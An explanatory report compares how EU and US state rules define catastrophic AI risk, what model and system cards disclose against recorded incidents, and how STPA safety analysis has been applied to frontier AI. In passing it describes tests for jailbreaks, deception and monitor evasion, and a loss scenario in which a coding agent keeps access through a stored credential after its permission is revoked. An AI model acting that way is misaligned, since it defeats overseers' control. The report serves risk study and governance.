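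| Types of risk | Risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole | Assets | Use it to compile risks that could be systemic |
| Sources of risk | 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors | Mechanisms, hazards and risk factors | Use it to analyse those risks and decide which are systemic |
| Specified risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Mostly mechanisms | Always treat them as systemic, and set capability tiers for them |

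Propensities are a model's tendencies, such as making things up or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances are what its circumstances allow it to do, such as using tools or operating physical systems.

A developer that follows the Code first considers what is at stake, and the Code's examples include critical infrastructure, democratic processes, privacy, non-human welfare and the concentration of power. The developer then considers where each risk would come from. It has to treat a risk as systemic if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale.

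The list of sources includes the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model, and the vulnerability of whatever they might damage. Capability thresholds leave out all of these factors.

For every systemic risk, the developer must write scenarios, test the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm, though a rating such as "moderate" is enough for the estimate. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. These duties apply however the developer identified the risk, but the rules are stricter for the four specified risks. The developer must always treat these four as systemic and define measurable tiers of capability for each, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

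A developer could therefore consider risks to privacy, conclude that none is systemic and assess them no further, but it must always assess cyber offence. Under the Code, developers start from assets when they search for risks, but the risks they must always assess are defined by mechanism.

The cases above come out differently under the Code, which has no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require a single incident:

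| How the 120 people die | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised agent attacks the grid | Covered | Covered | Covered as cyber offence |
| A hacker approves each step of the attack | Covered | Not covered | Covered as cyber offence |
| An agent running the grid makes a mistake | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Depends on the developer's analysis |
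| A gang's agent makes 40 separate attacks | Covered as one scheme | Probably not covered | Probably covered as cyber offence |

The mistaken agent is the hardest case for the Code. The Code lists major accidents and critical infrastructure among its examples, and unreliable performance among its sources of risk. But a developer might argue that a weaker model could have made the same mistake, so the risk would not be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Someone could also call the mistake a loss of control, since the Code's wording on loss of control is broad.

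The developer's earlier analysis matters less after an accident. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers must report within two days if a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The two-day deadline depends on what happened to the infrastructure, regardless of how the model caused it. A ten-day blackout might not trigger that deadline, because it might not count as irreversible.

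### New York and the changes of 2026

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the whole text, and the new version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as SB 53. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, reaches the same conclusion. All four cases therefore have the same result as in California.

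The two states differ more on enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California gives them 15 days and can fine them up to $1 million. New York may also find it easier to correct the definition, because from 2028 a new state office will report every year and can recommend changes to any part of the law. California's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations, but only about which models and developers the law covers. No one in either state has a standing duty to check whether the list of mechanisms is still right.

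California's definition appears to have stayed the same through 2026, though the state added rules around it. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent verification and auditing in September. The laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit under SB 53 would therefore presumably check only how a company handles the risks in the definition.

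In November, Newsom released recommendations for stricter rules, including state safety standards, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). None of this is law yet. Recursive self-improvement is another mechanism, so wider incident reporting might do more than the cap to close the gaps, depending on which incidents it covers.

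### Why name mechanisms at all?

Politics partly explains California's wording. The same Assembly committee's September analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), says that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and that one of the changes was to merge dangerous capabilities into catastrophic risk. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

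The texts give some support to better reasons for naming mechanisms, including fair notice. A developer that knows the list can decide which tests to run before releasing a model, whereas a duty to assess every possible route to 51 deaths would have no obvious end. SB 53 reflects a similar concern about who is covered, since the yearly review must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them. The EU's drafters also wanted to limit the burden. The chairs who led the work on the European Commission's chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

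Another reason to list mechanisms is that people use general-purpose models so widely that a model will have played some part in many disasters. If a coach company plans a trip with a chatbot and the coach goes off a mountain road, killing 55 people, it would be silly to call this a catastrophic AI risk. A list of mechanisms excludes the crash, but the requirement that the developer "materially contribute" to the harm would probably exclude it too, so the list adds less protection against counting such cases than it seems to.

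The argument from enforceability works well before any harm occurs, because a regulator can more easily check whether a company has tested its model for help with nerve agents than whether it has thought hard enough about public safety. The EU's insistence on measurable tiers makes sense for the same reason. The argument is weaker after a disaster, when the number of deaths is usually easier to establish than the mechanism. In the blackout example, California's attorney general might have to find out how closely the hacker supervised the model, and the best evidence could be on the hacker's laptop. Murder also depends on a person's state of mind, so applying that part of the definition to an AI agent means deciding what state of mind to attribute to it.

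These reasons would better justify a closed list if the law imposed heavy duties, such as liability for every death. But SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish documents, follow their own frameworks and report incidents. Assessing a few more routes to mass death would cost a company with $500 million in revenue very little.

A closed list also fits badly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, because companies hold much of the expertise. If so, the state should most want to learn about dangers that legislators hadn't thought of, but the definition lets companies leave those out.

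California could keep its list for notice and enforcement, and also require developers to describe any other ways they know their models could cause harm on the same scale. The EU's list of assets already works roughly this way. Its weakness is that developers decide which additional risks are systemic, and they have a commercial reason to find few.

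## What do model cards report, and does it match the harm that has occurred?

Most model cards report no risks, and the rest mostly describe technical faults and bias. About half of recorded AI incidents involve such problems, so developers have reason to focus on them, but they write far less about fraud and manipulation than the incidents would suggest. Frontier developers publish longer documents called system cards, which mostly describe what a model can do and how it behaves in tests. Some of those tests concern disasters that have never happened, so we shouldn't expect them to match past harm.

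### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with every trained model. It would describe the model's intended uses, how its accuracy varied between groups of people, and any ethical concerns. They asked developers to identify who might be harmed and how likely and how severe the harm would be, or to say that they didn't know. This was a reasonable request for their two examples, a model that detected smiles in photographs and one that detected toxic comments, because such models have few likely uses.

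System cards are much longer than model cards. Developers use them to describe the safeguards around a model and to explain why they consider a release acceptable under their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its extra safeguards stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Someone who knew only the model's abilities couldn't tell which version was safer to release to the public.

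### What developers wrote in half a million cards

The largest study of ordinary model cards is *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. In July 2024, its researchers collected all 461,181 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 of the cards, or 14 per cent, had a section on risks, limitations, misuse or similar topics, down from 17 per cent in 2022. Of these sections, 52,983 contained only the template's request for information. Just 9,668 cards described any risks, and many had text copied from another card. Removing the copies left 2,672 cards.

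They then used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract each risk as a short phrase such as "makes mistakes". Its output matched that of human readers 90 per cent of the time on a sample of 50 cards. The extraction produced 3,588 distinct risks, which they cut to 2,863 by removing near-duplicates by hand. GPT-4o also sorted the risks into the seven domains of the MIT repository, with 84 per cent agreement on another sample.

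For comparison, the researchers used the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, which collects risks from published frameworks. They also used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI.

| Domain | Developers' cards | MIT repository | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures, discrimination and toxicity (two domains) | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
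| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers presumably report technical faults because they see them during testing. One card in the catalogue mentions "misclassification due to tokenization", meaning errors caused by how the model splits up text. Such an error does no harm until someone relies on the result, and many cards don't mention who might.

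The gap between the cards and the incidents is largest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 per cent of incidents, almost four times the share of *all* malicious use in the cards. In one incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The developer of one text-to-video model had listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk, but this is an ability that could lead to fraud, defamation or a harmless advertisement.

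*The AI Model Risk Catalog* describes malicious use as a blind spot for academic researchers too. That seems harsh, since the difference between 17 and 22 per cent could easily come from what journalists choose to cover. The kinds of models on Hugging Face may also explain part of the developers' gap, since 62 per cent are language models and many scams depend on imitating a face or voice. The comparison also counts copied text each time it appears, so it measures what the cards contain better than what developers thought about. However, the two largest categories keep almost the same shares when each distinct risk is counted once, so copying probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

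### One system card, section by section

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has seven main sections after the introductory material. The table below sorts them by whether OpenAI is testing a capability (what the model can do) or a behaviour (what it tends to do).

| Section | What OpenAI tests | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | Responses to difficult requests, including from users under 18 | Behaviour |
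| Robustness | Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) and to instructions hidden in material the model reads | Behaviour under attack |
| Health | Answers to health questions, and simulated conversations about mental health | Capability and behaviour, with a likely victim in view |
| Hallucinations | False statements in the kinds of cases that users have flagged | Behaviour |
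| Alignment | Whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or misbehaves in realistic workplaces | Behaviour |
| Monitorability | Whether people can detect what the model is doing, and whether it can evade a monitor | Capability and behaviour |
| Preparedness | Abilities in the categories that OpenAI's safety framework tracks | Capability |

None of the seven sections is mainly about harm to someone. The health section comes closest, because bad advice could clearly hurt a person in distress, but it is only about two pages long. The alignment section is about 23 pages and the monitorability section about 28.

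Even where OpenAI identifies the people at risk, it measures the model's answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that the company developed with more than 170 mental health experts. After the update, 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted. This is probably good for people in distress, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them avoided harm. That depends on how many would have received a bad answer and what they would have done next.

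The alignment section does include one step towards estimating risk. OpenAI simulates how its own staff use the model for programming and forecasts misbehaviour from the results. A forecast like this is more informative than a laboratory test about how often something might go wrong in practice. We would still need to know what the model had access to, since the same disobedience might spoil a draft or delete a company's records.

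Later cards have a similar emphasis. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, the results for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement come first, followed by safeguards and then threat modelling. Threat modelling is where one would expect to read about who might use an ability and against whom. (OpenAI may well have done this work before the tests, whatever the order of the document.)

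Anthropic's card for the next version of its model, released the same month, covers at least one subject that ordinary model cards neglect. Mowshowitz's section-by-section review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), identifies a part on malicious influence campaigns. The card also includes a model welfare assessment, one of the few parts of any system card that starts from a possible victim, in this case the model itself.

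### Six mechanisms in the incident record

The AI Incident Database can also show how harm came about. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report for CSET, studied more than 200 of its incidents and traced each one from the use of an AI system to the damage. The result was a list of six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps make sexual images of people without their consent |
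| Misuse | Forum users make a voice generator imitate celebrities saying hateful things |
| Attacks on AI systems | People defeat a chatbot's safeguards to get instructions for crimes |
| AI failures | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculates home care for more than 19 per cent of the disabled people in a programme |
| Failures of human oversight | Reviewers trust software that flagged 97 per cent of English tests as suspicious, and the UK cancels thousands of visas |
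| Integration harm | A scheduling tool at Starbucks works as intended but leaves staff with unpredictable hours and pay |

The first three mechanisms are intentional and the last three are not. To check the list, Hoffmann applied it to a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure was the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. For another 48, there was too little information to tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to do harm.

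A system card like Astra's reports tests for misuse, attacks and failures. The other three mechanisms are harder to cover. A developer who builds an app to do harm is unlikely to publish an honest card about it. Oversight can fail even if the model's behaviour is easy to monitor, because the reviewers may be tired, badly trained or too ready to trust a machine. The Starbucks tool could have passed any test of how well it predicted customer numbers, because the problem was that the company put savings ahead of its staff's need for regular hours.

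### Does harm increase with capability?

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly with model capabilities". Much of the evidence comes from cases where a simple system did serious damage, such as COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The analysis covered more than 18,000 people. The program likely contributed to thousands of unjust decisions about bail and sentencing.

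These cases show that a system doesn't have to be very capable to hurt a lot of people. They don't establish how strongly capability correlates with harm, and the report doesn't calculate that. To calculate it, we would need to know how many systems at each level of capability were in use and how many people each one affected. Simple systems might make up most of the recorded cases just because courts, employers and welfare offices have used them for longer.

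The finding is a good objection to policies that cover only the most powerful models, such as SB 53, which doesn't cover systems like COMPAS. It is a weaker objection to capability thresholds, which developers use for a few kinds of harm that weak models can do little to cause. Even if harm correlates weakly with capability overall, harm from cyberattacks, for example, could still rise steeply as models become more capable.

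### Who gets hurt by generative AI?

The findings change if we leave out the older systems. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, covers all 499 incidents in two public databases that involved AI producing text, images, audio or video. For each incident, the researchers recorded up to two harms, up to two kinds of victim and every contributing failure. Two of them trained together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and then settled their disagreements.

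Failures in how people used the system contributed to 301 of the incidents, and 198 involved malicious use. Problems in development and evaluation, such as false statements by the model or broken safeguards, contributed to 118. The most common harm was impersonation or identity theft, with 108 cases, followed by political manipulation, with 95. There were 52 cases of financial loss and 46 of sexualization. Five incidents involved loss of life.

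Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't been using the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic video. False statements most often harmed users, while malicious or undisclosed use mainly harmed outsiders. The tests in system cards therefore protect different people depending on which failure they measure. Reducing hallucinations, for example, will help users a lot but do little for people whose faces are copied into fake videos.

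A harm can also have more than one cause. In several cases, a lawyer or someone else presented a court with information that a model had made up. The researchers coded both the model's hallucination and the user's failure to check it, because the harm required both. Even if a model card warned about hallucination, only the user could make sure the output was checked.

Malicious use contributed to about 40 per cent of the generative AI incidents, whereas AI failures were the most common mechanism in Hoffmann's broader sample. These results are compatible because different types of model cause harm in different ways. A classifier in a welfare office mostly does harm through its errors, but a voice generator can work perfectly and still do harm when someone misuses it. Whether a card matches the harm that has occurred therefore depends on the type of model, and an average over half a million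 cards can't show whether any particular card does.

### What an incident count leaves out

Both databases depend heavily on public reports, and journalists cover some harms much more than others. They are more likely to report a deepfake of a politician than an employee secretly using a chatbot for work. Companies, meanwhile, have little reason to publicise problems they find during testing. The databases also miss harms that build up slowly, because they define an incident as a single event. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* found only two incidents of environmental harm, but we can infer almost nothing from that count about how much environmental harm generative AI does.

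Incident counts also don't measure severity. Google's image search once showed a Barbie doll as the first female result for "CEO", below 11 rows of men. The database has one entry for this, and it might also have only one for an algorithm that affected thousands of defendants. Some of the harm is also hypothetical, because the Carnegie Mellon researchers coded the worst plausible case when a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, the researchers assumed the decision was wrong.

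The record is least useful for harm on a scale that hasn't happened before. The AI Incident Database has existed for about six years. If AI had a constant 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, a record that long would have a 94 per cent chance (0.99⁶) of containing none. So we should expect an empty record whether the danger is negligible or serious. The chance is also unlikely to be constant, because models have changed so quickly. All the incidents in these studies happened before any model could break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. Two models did so in 2026. For unprecedented harm, a capability test is better evidence than a count of past incidents.

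Finally, developers often don't know where people will use their models. Someone can download a model from Hugging Face, retrain it and build it into a product that the original developer never hears about. In the Carnegie Mellon data, whenever the researchers could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Mitchell and colleagues could ask who would suffer from a faulty smile detector, but that question has no comparable answer for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and runs errands.

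Developers could still describe the situations in which harm might occur, which *The AI Model Risk Catalog* recommends as a minimum for any statement of risk. "Outputs realistic faces" would then become something like "a criminal could imitate a relative on a video call and ask for money", which identifies a victim and suggests a safeguard. For harms that depend on a particular workplace or police force, Hoffmann recommends that the organisation adopting the system assess its effects beforehand and consult the people affected, which at Starbucks would have meant asking staff about their hours.

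## How does safety engineering start from what must not be lost, and has it worked for frontier AI?

Some safety engineers decide what must not be lost before they look at what could go wrong. Researchers have tried this on frontier AI and found plausible weaknesses in how companies manage it, but they haven't shown that starting from losses finds more than starting elsewhere. The most detailed attempt also leaves human deaths off its list of losses.

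Leveson's method for doing this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is common in aviation, defence and the car industry. It starts from losses, then identifies the hazards that could lead to them, the rules that would prevent those hazards, and the ways people or machines could break those rules.

### STPA in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations and drug infusions. The system moves appointments when somebody cancels and holds a few slots for emergencies. Doctors can override it.

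The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to first ask what each group with a stake in the system values, and then turn each answer into a loss. In a hospital, patients value their health and privacy, so two losses are that patients die or get worse, and that their medical records leak. The hospital exists to treat people, so a third loss is that it can no longer do so. "The scheduler makes a mistake" doesn't belong on this list because it is a possible cause of a loss.

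Next, the analysts look for hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Each hazard has three parts:

hazard = system + unsafe condition + link to losses

In this case, the schedule (the system) leaves a patient waiting longer than is medically safe (the condition), which could lead to the patient's death (the loss). Many patients who wait too long will be fine, but in the worst case a tumour spreads. The handbook recommends listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and not using the word "unsafe" in them. The hospital can measure how long patients wait, but "the schedule is unsafe" gives it nothing to check.

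A safety constraint is a requirement that rules out a hazard. In this case, every patient must get treatment within the medically safe time. If a patient passes that limit, a second constraint requires the hospital to find out and arrange treatment at once. Neither constraint specifies a solution, so the hospital could meet them with software, more staff or a weekly phone call.

The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what information comes back. Managers set the scheduler's priorities, doctors record how urgent each case is, and the scheduler assigns the appointments. Information about waiting times and test results flows back up. Every person or system that gives commands, including the scheduler, relies on a picture of the situation that may be wrong. An arrow means only that a command can be given, not that it will be obeyed. Drawing the diagram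 can itself expose a problem, such as a doctor who can override a booking but is never told that the scheduler has moved it.

After that, the analysts go through each command and ask when it would cause a hazard. There are four possibilities:

| How a command can be unsafe | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The scheduler doesn't bring an infusion forward after a blood test shows that the patient is getting worse |
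| Someone gives it when they shouldn't | The scheduler postpones an urgent operation to make room for a routine one |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The scheduler books an operation for the day before the tests that the surgeon needs |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The scheduler stops holding an emergency slot an hour before the ambulance arrives |

The handbook describes these four types as provably complete, but the analysts may still miss examples of each type. The analysts include an unsafe command even if the hospital already has a safeguard against it, because in the worst case the safeguard fails too, for example if the doctor who normally checks the schedule is off sick.

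Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios to explain why each unsafe command might occur. In the first row of the table, the laboratory might send the blood test result to the patient's record while the scheduler reads only the original referral, which calls the case routine. The doctor sees the result and assumes the scheduler has seen it too. The analysts also consider good commands that have no effect, such as when the scheduler might bring the infusion forward but send the message to an old phone number.

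In the blood test scenario, the laboratory, the record and the scheduler all work as their designers intended, and the patient still waits too long. The handbook gives a real example of the same kind. Pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator but not in the aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software left out the dip, so the pilots pressed harder and for longer.

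### Fault trees, failure modes and bow-ties

Older methods differ in where they start. A fault tree starts with a bad event and works back to its causes, connecting them with "and" and "or". For an urgent patient to wait too long, the scheduler might have to misjudge the case *and* the doctor might have to miss the error. If the scheduler misjudges one booking in 1,000 and the doctor independently misses one error in ten, the chance per booking is:

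0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

If the doctor sees only the scheduler's summary, the two are no longer independent. The doctor might miss nearly every error, and the chance would then be close to one in 1,000.

Failure mode and effects analysis works forward from a system's components. Engineers list the ways each one could fail and trace the effects. They would probably notice that the link to the laboratory could go down, but they could more easily overlook the scheduler that reads only the referral, because it is working as specified.

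A bow-tie diagram puts a bad event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards along the lines that connect them. If the event is a patient waiting too long, the doctor's check belongs on the left because it can prevent the wait. A nurse's phone call to ask about new symptoms belongs on the right because it limits the damage.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) criticizes these tools for assuming that accidents come from failing parts. One of its examples is a reactor that exploded at a Shell chemical plant at Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. Operators were restarting the reactor when an automatic system closed off the exhaust to keep liquid out of it. The system worked as designed, but it also trapped gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst. The operators had added heat because they thought the reactor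 was starting too slowly. Everyone believed the catalyst couldn't react with the liquid they were heating, because nobody had repeated the tests after the catalyst's composition changed.

Researchers have further reasons to avoid the older tools when studying AI. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected fault trees and bow-ties partly because these assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, and combine their failure rates. A neural network doesn't divide like that, and an AI system might fail in ways that nobody had diagrammed.

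These are good objections to looking only for broken parts, but they have little to do with where the analysis starts. A fault tree, like STPA, starts from a bad outcome. If STPA finds more, that is more likely because it covers commands, information and mistaken beliefs as well as broken parts.

### Assets or threats in information security

People who protect computer systems have a similar choice. A bulletin from the US standards agency, NIST (2012), lists threats, vulnerabilities and impact among the things a risk assessor has to determine, and the guide it describes, SP 800-30, lets the assessor start from any of the three. The international standard ISO/IEC 27005 offers one approach based on events and another based on assets.

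At the hospital, an assessor who starts from threats might begin with a criminal gang that locks computers and demands a ransom, then work out how the gang could get in and what it could reach. An assessor who starts from assets would begin with the patient records and the treatment schedule, then ask what could make them unavailable. The answers would include the gang, but also a burst pipe above the server room. In principle, both assessors consider the same factors in a different order.

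Some engineers start from the losses they must prevent and others start from threats or components, and both are respectable professional approaches. A developer that starts with what its model can do is working much like the second group. This is a sound way to begin, provided the developer traces each ability through to the people it could hurt.

### A coding agent and six losses

The most detailed application of STPA to frontier AI considered here is by Carlucci and colleagues, who analyzed an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They studied a generic company instead of a real one, and reconstructed its safeguards from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. They listed six losses and eight hazards, and recorded which hazards could lead to which losses. The right-hand column below shows the number of these links.

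| What the developer could lose | Hazards that could cause the loss, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property or proprietary information | 6 |
| Integrity regarding its ethical standards or safety policies | 6 |
| Reputation | 8 |
| Revenue or shareholder value | 3 |
| Regulatory compliance or legal standing | 7 |
| Human agency or control over its infrastructure or code | 7 |

Hazards and losses are linked in 37 of 48 possible pairs, so the list of losses does little to distinguish the hazards. Any of the eight hazards could damage the company's reputation, whether the agent has more permissions than its task requires or the company has become unable to switch it off safely. Engineers also more often treat the last loss as a hazard, as in other discussions of loss of control.

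The control structure has three controllers: the safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The agent takes instructions from the engineer but controls the code. One unsafe action the agent could take is running commands that go beyond its task. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model write about 250 loss scenarios. These were too detailed to be useful, so they had a second model group them into about 30 types. In one type, an engineer revokes a permission, but the agent keeps its access through a credential it stored earlier. The analysis found that human oversight could come too late or weaken over time without any component failing.

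Four duties have no named owner in the public documents: maintaining the policy on what the model may access, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents to the state. A regulator could follow up this finding more easily than the others. SB 53 requires the assessments and the incident reports, so outsiders might expect to learn who is responsible for them. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have assigned all four duties without publishing the names. They also found a role with the authority to deploy a model internally before its full audit, but none with the authority to cut a deployment back.

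This finding came from a companion method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which takes a written plan for running a system and checks whether someone is there to give each command and whether there is some way to learn what happened. Because the method starts from documents, the missing owners it found are not evidence that starting from losses works.

Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings by likelihood or severity. They had no data on how often things go wrong inside these companies, and thought estimates from public documents would look more precise than they were.

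### Starting from the AI system

Wisakanto and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance that a sequence of events will damage a reactor's core. In their version, assessors start with aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what its surroundings allow it to do. They then trace how each aspect could harm society or the biosphere, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

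The estimates are in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is no record of past catastrophes to calculate a precise figure from. An assessor might estimate the probability of a harm at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year, and must write down the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate. The tool then combines the estimates into a report card.

The two teams disagree about whether the risk of loss of control can be quantified. Carlucci and colleagues think the attempt breaks down at every stage, because there is no agreed way to divide the route into steps, no catastrophic case has ever occurred, and tests of what models tend to do are still immature. They accept numbers more readily for cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard breakdown of the steps and decades of experience. Broad bands avoid false precision, but without data an assessor could still choose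 the wrong band. Even so, companies have to make some guess when they decide whether to release a model, and a guess is easier to challenge when it is written down.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also works forwards, from hazard to consequence. It covers six risks: cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk, geopolitical risk, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent such as a virus, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

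The paper treats a capability as the hazard partly because that fits what developers test. But it doesn't fit Leveson's narrower definition of a hazard, because people may want the capability. Researchers looking for new medicines, for example, want a model that understands biology.

The paper also rates each risk on seven dimensions, including whether somebody intends the harm and whether it reaches people outside the activity that causes it. It rates CBRN risk as "internalized", meaning the harm mostly stays with those directly involved. That seems wrong for an epidemic, since most of the victims would have had nothing to do with the model or the attack.

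An analysis that Barrett and colleagues published in December 2025 used STPA but set no upper limit on the losses, which could include economic collapse, authoritarian control or human extinction. Comparing the four studies shows that the starting point doesn't determine whose harm gets counted:

| Study | Starting point | Whose harm it considers |
|---|---|---|
| Carlucci and colleagues (STPA part) | Losses | The developer's |
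| Barrett and colleagues | Losses | Anyone's, up to all of humanity |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Aspects of the AI system | Society's and the biosphere's |
| *Dimensional Characterization* | Familiar risks and model capabilities | People's, the economy's and the environment's |

An analysis that starts from what must not be lost protects only what is on its list. Someone worried about mass death would therefore get more from Wisakanto and colleagues, who start from mechanisms, than from Carlucci and colleagues, who start from six losses.

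### Has it worked?

STPA has worked for frontier AI in the sense that people can apply it. Carlucci and colleagues did so without changing the standard procedure, and the limits of public information were less of a problem than they expected. But they haven't confirmed that any of the hazards occurs inside a real company, which would take access to its records.

They also say that their findings would not have emerged from studying the model alone. This is plausible, since testing a model's abilities won't show who is allowed to pause it. But it supports studying the whole organisation, which an analyst could do starting from either assets or mechanisms. None of these studies used both approaches on the same AI system, so we can't tell from them which approach finds more.

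A single comparison wouldn't settle it either. Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. If a team that started from losses found 40 hazards and a team that started from capabilities found 30, the difference might come from the analysts rather than the methods. A fair test would need several teams for each method and a check of which hazards were real.

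The closest thing to such a test is a 2022 study of a fertilizer plant, which Leveson calls the most scientific comparison between STPA and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the chemical industry's usual method. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a plant looking for deviations from normal operation, such as a pipe with no flow. An experienced team did this before the plant opened and recommended 436 actions, but it missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the plant opened and knowing nothing about the fire. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time, but it identified the causes of the incident and the remedies.

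The result is impressive, but the test favoured STPA because the HAZOP had already missed the cause of an incident at this plant. A fair sample would also include plants where STPA had missed something. Leveson originated STPA, so she has an interest in the outcome, though she acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons. The two methods also differ in more than their starting points. Many of the problems that only the STPA team found involved missing logic in the automation, or operators with wrong assumptions about it. The team may have found them because it modelled the controllers, rather than because it began by writing down the losses.

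The FAA, the US aviation regulator, sponsored a project in which experts from five organisations, including NASA and the European regulator, applied STPA to real systems. They considered whether it should replace or complement current methods. AI companies could run a similar trial on their own systems, using internal records that outside researchers lack.

### Whose losses count?

Carlucci and colleagues list only the developer's losses because they draw the system boundary around the company and take its developers and executives as the stakeholders. They treat loss of life and loss of human agency over critical infrastructure or the whole planet as losses to society, which they call a higher-level stakeholder. They concede that the developer's perspective "appears to understate the stakes".

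If thieves steal a model, the company loses intellectual property, while society faces the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology. Carlucci and colleagues think mixing losses to the company with losses to society would blur the boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

STPA doesn't require this separation. According to the *STPA Handbook*, a loss can be any outcome unacceptable to any stakeholder, and it may depend on things the designer doesn't control. The boundary limits the hazards. Engineers can list deaths among the losses and still keep the analysis focused, because the hazard is something they can prevent, such as a release from a chemical plant.

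Other analysts routinely put both kinds of loss on one list. An aviation example published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, lists death or serious injury to passengers or people near the aircraft first and reduced profit last. NIST asks for an attack's impact on "the organization and others".

A narrow list still has some merit. The handbook allows analysts to exclude losses if they document the exclusion, which Carlucci and colleagues do. It would also be hard to turn "loss of human agency over the planet" into a rule for reviewing code. But that difficulty is only a reason to exclude very vague losses, and the death of a patient whose infusion pump runs faulty code isn't vague. The study's definition of loss of control also refers to preventing "serious organisational or societal harms", so it sets out to cover harms to society but lists none among its losses.

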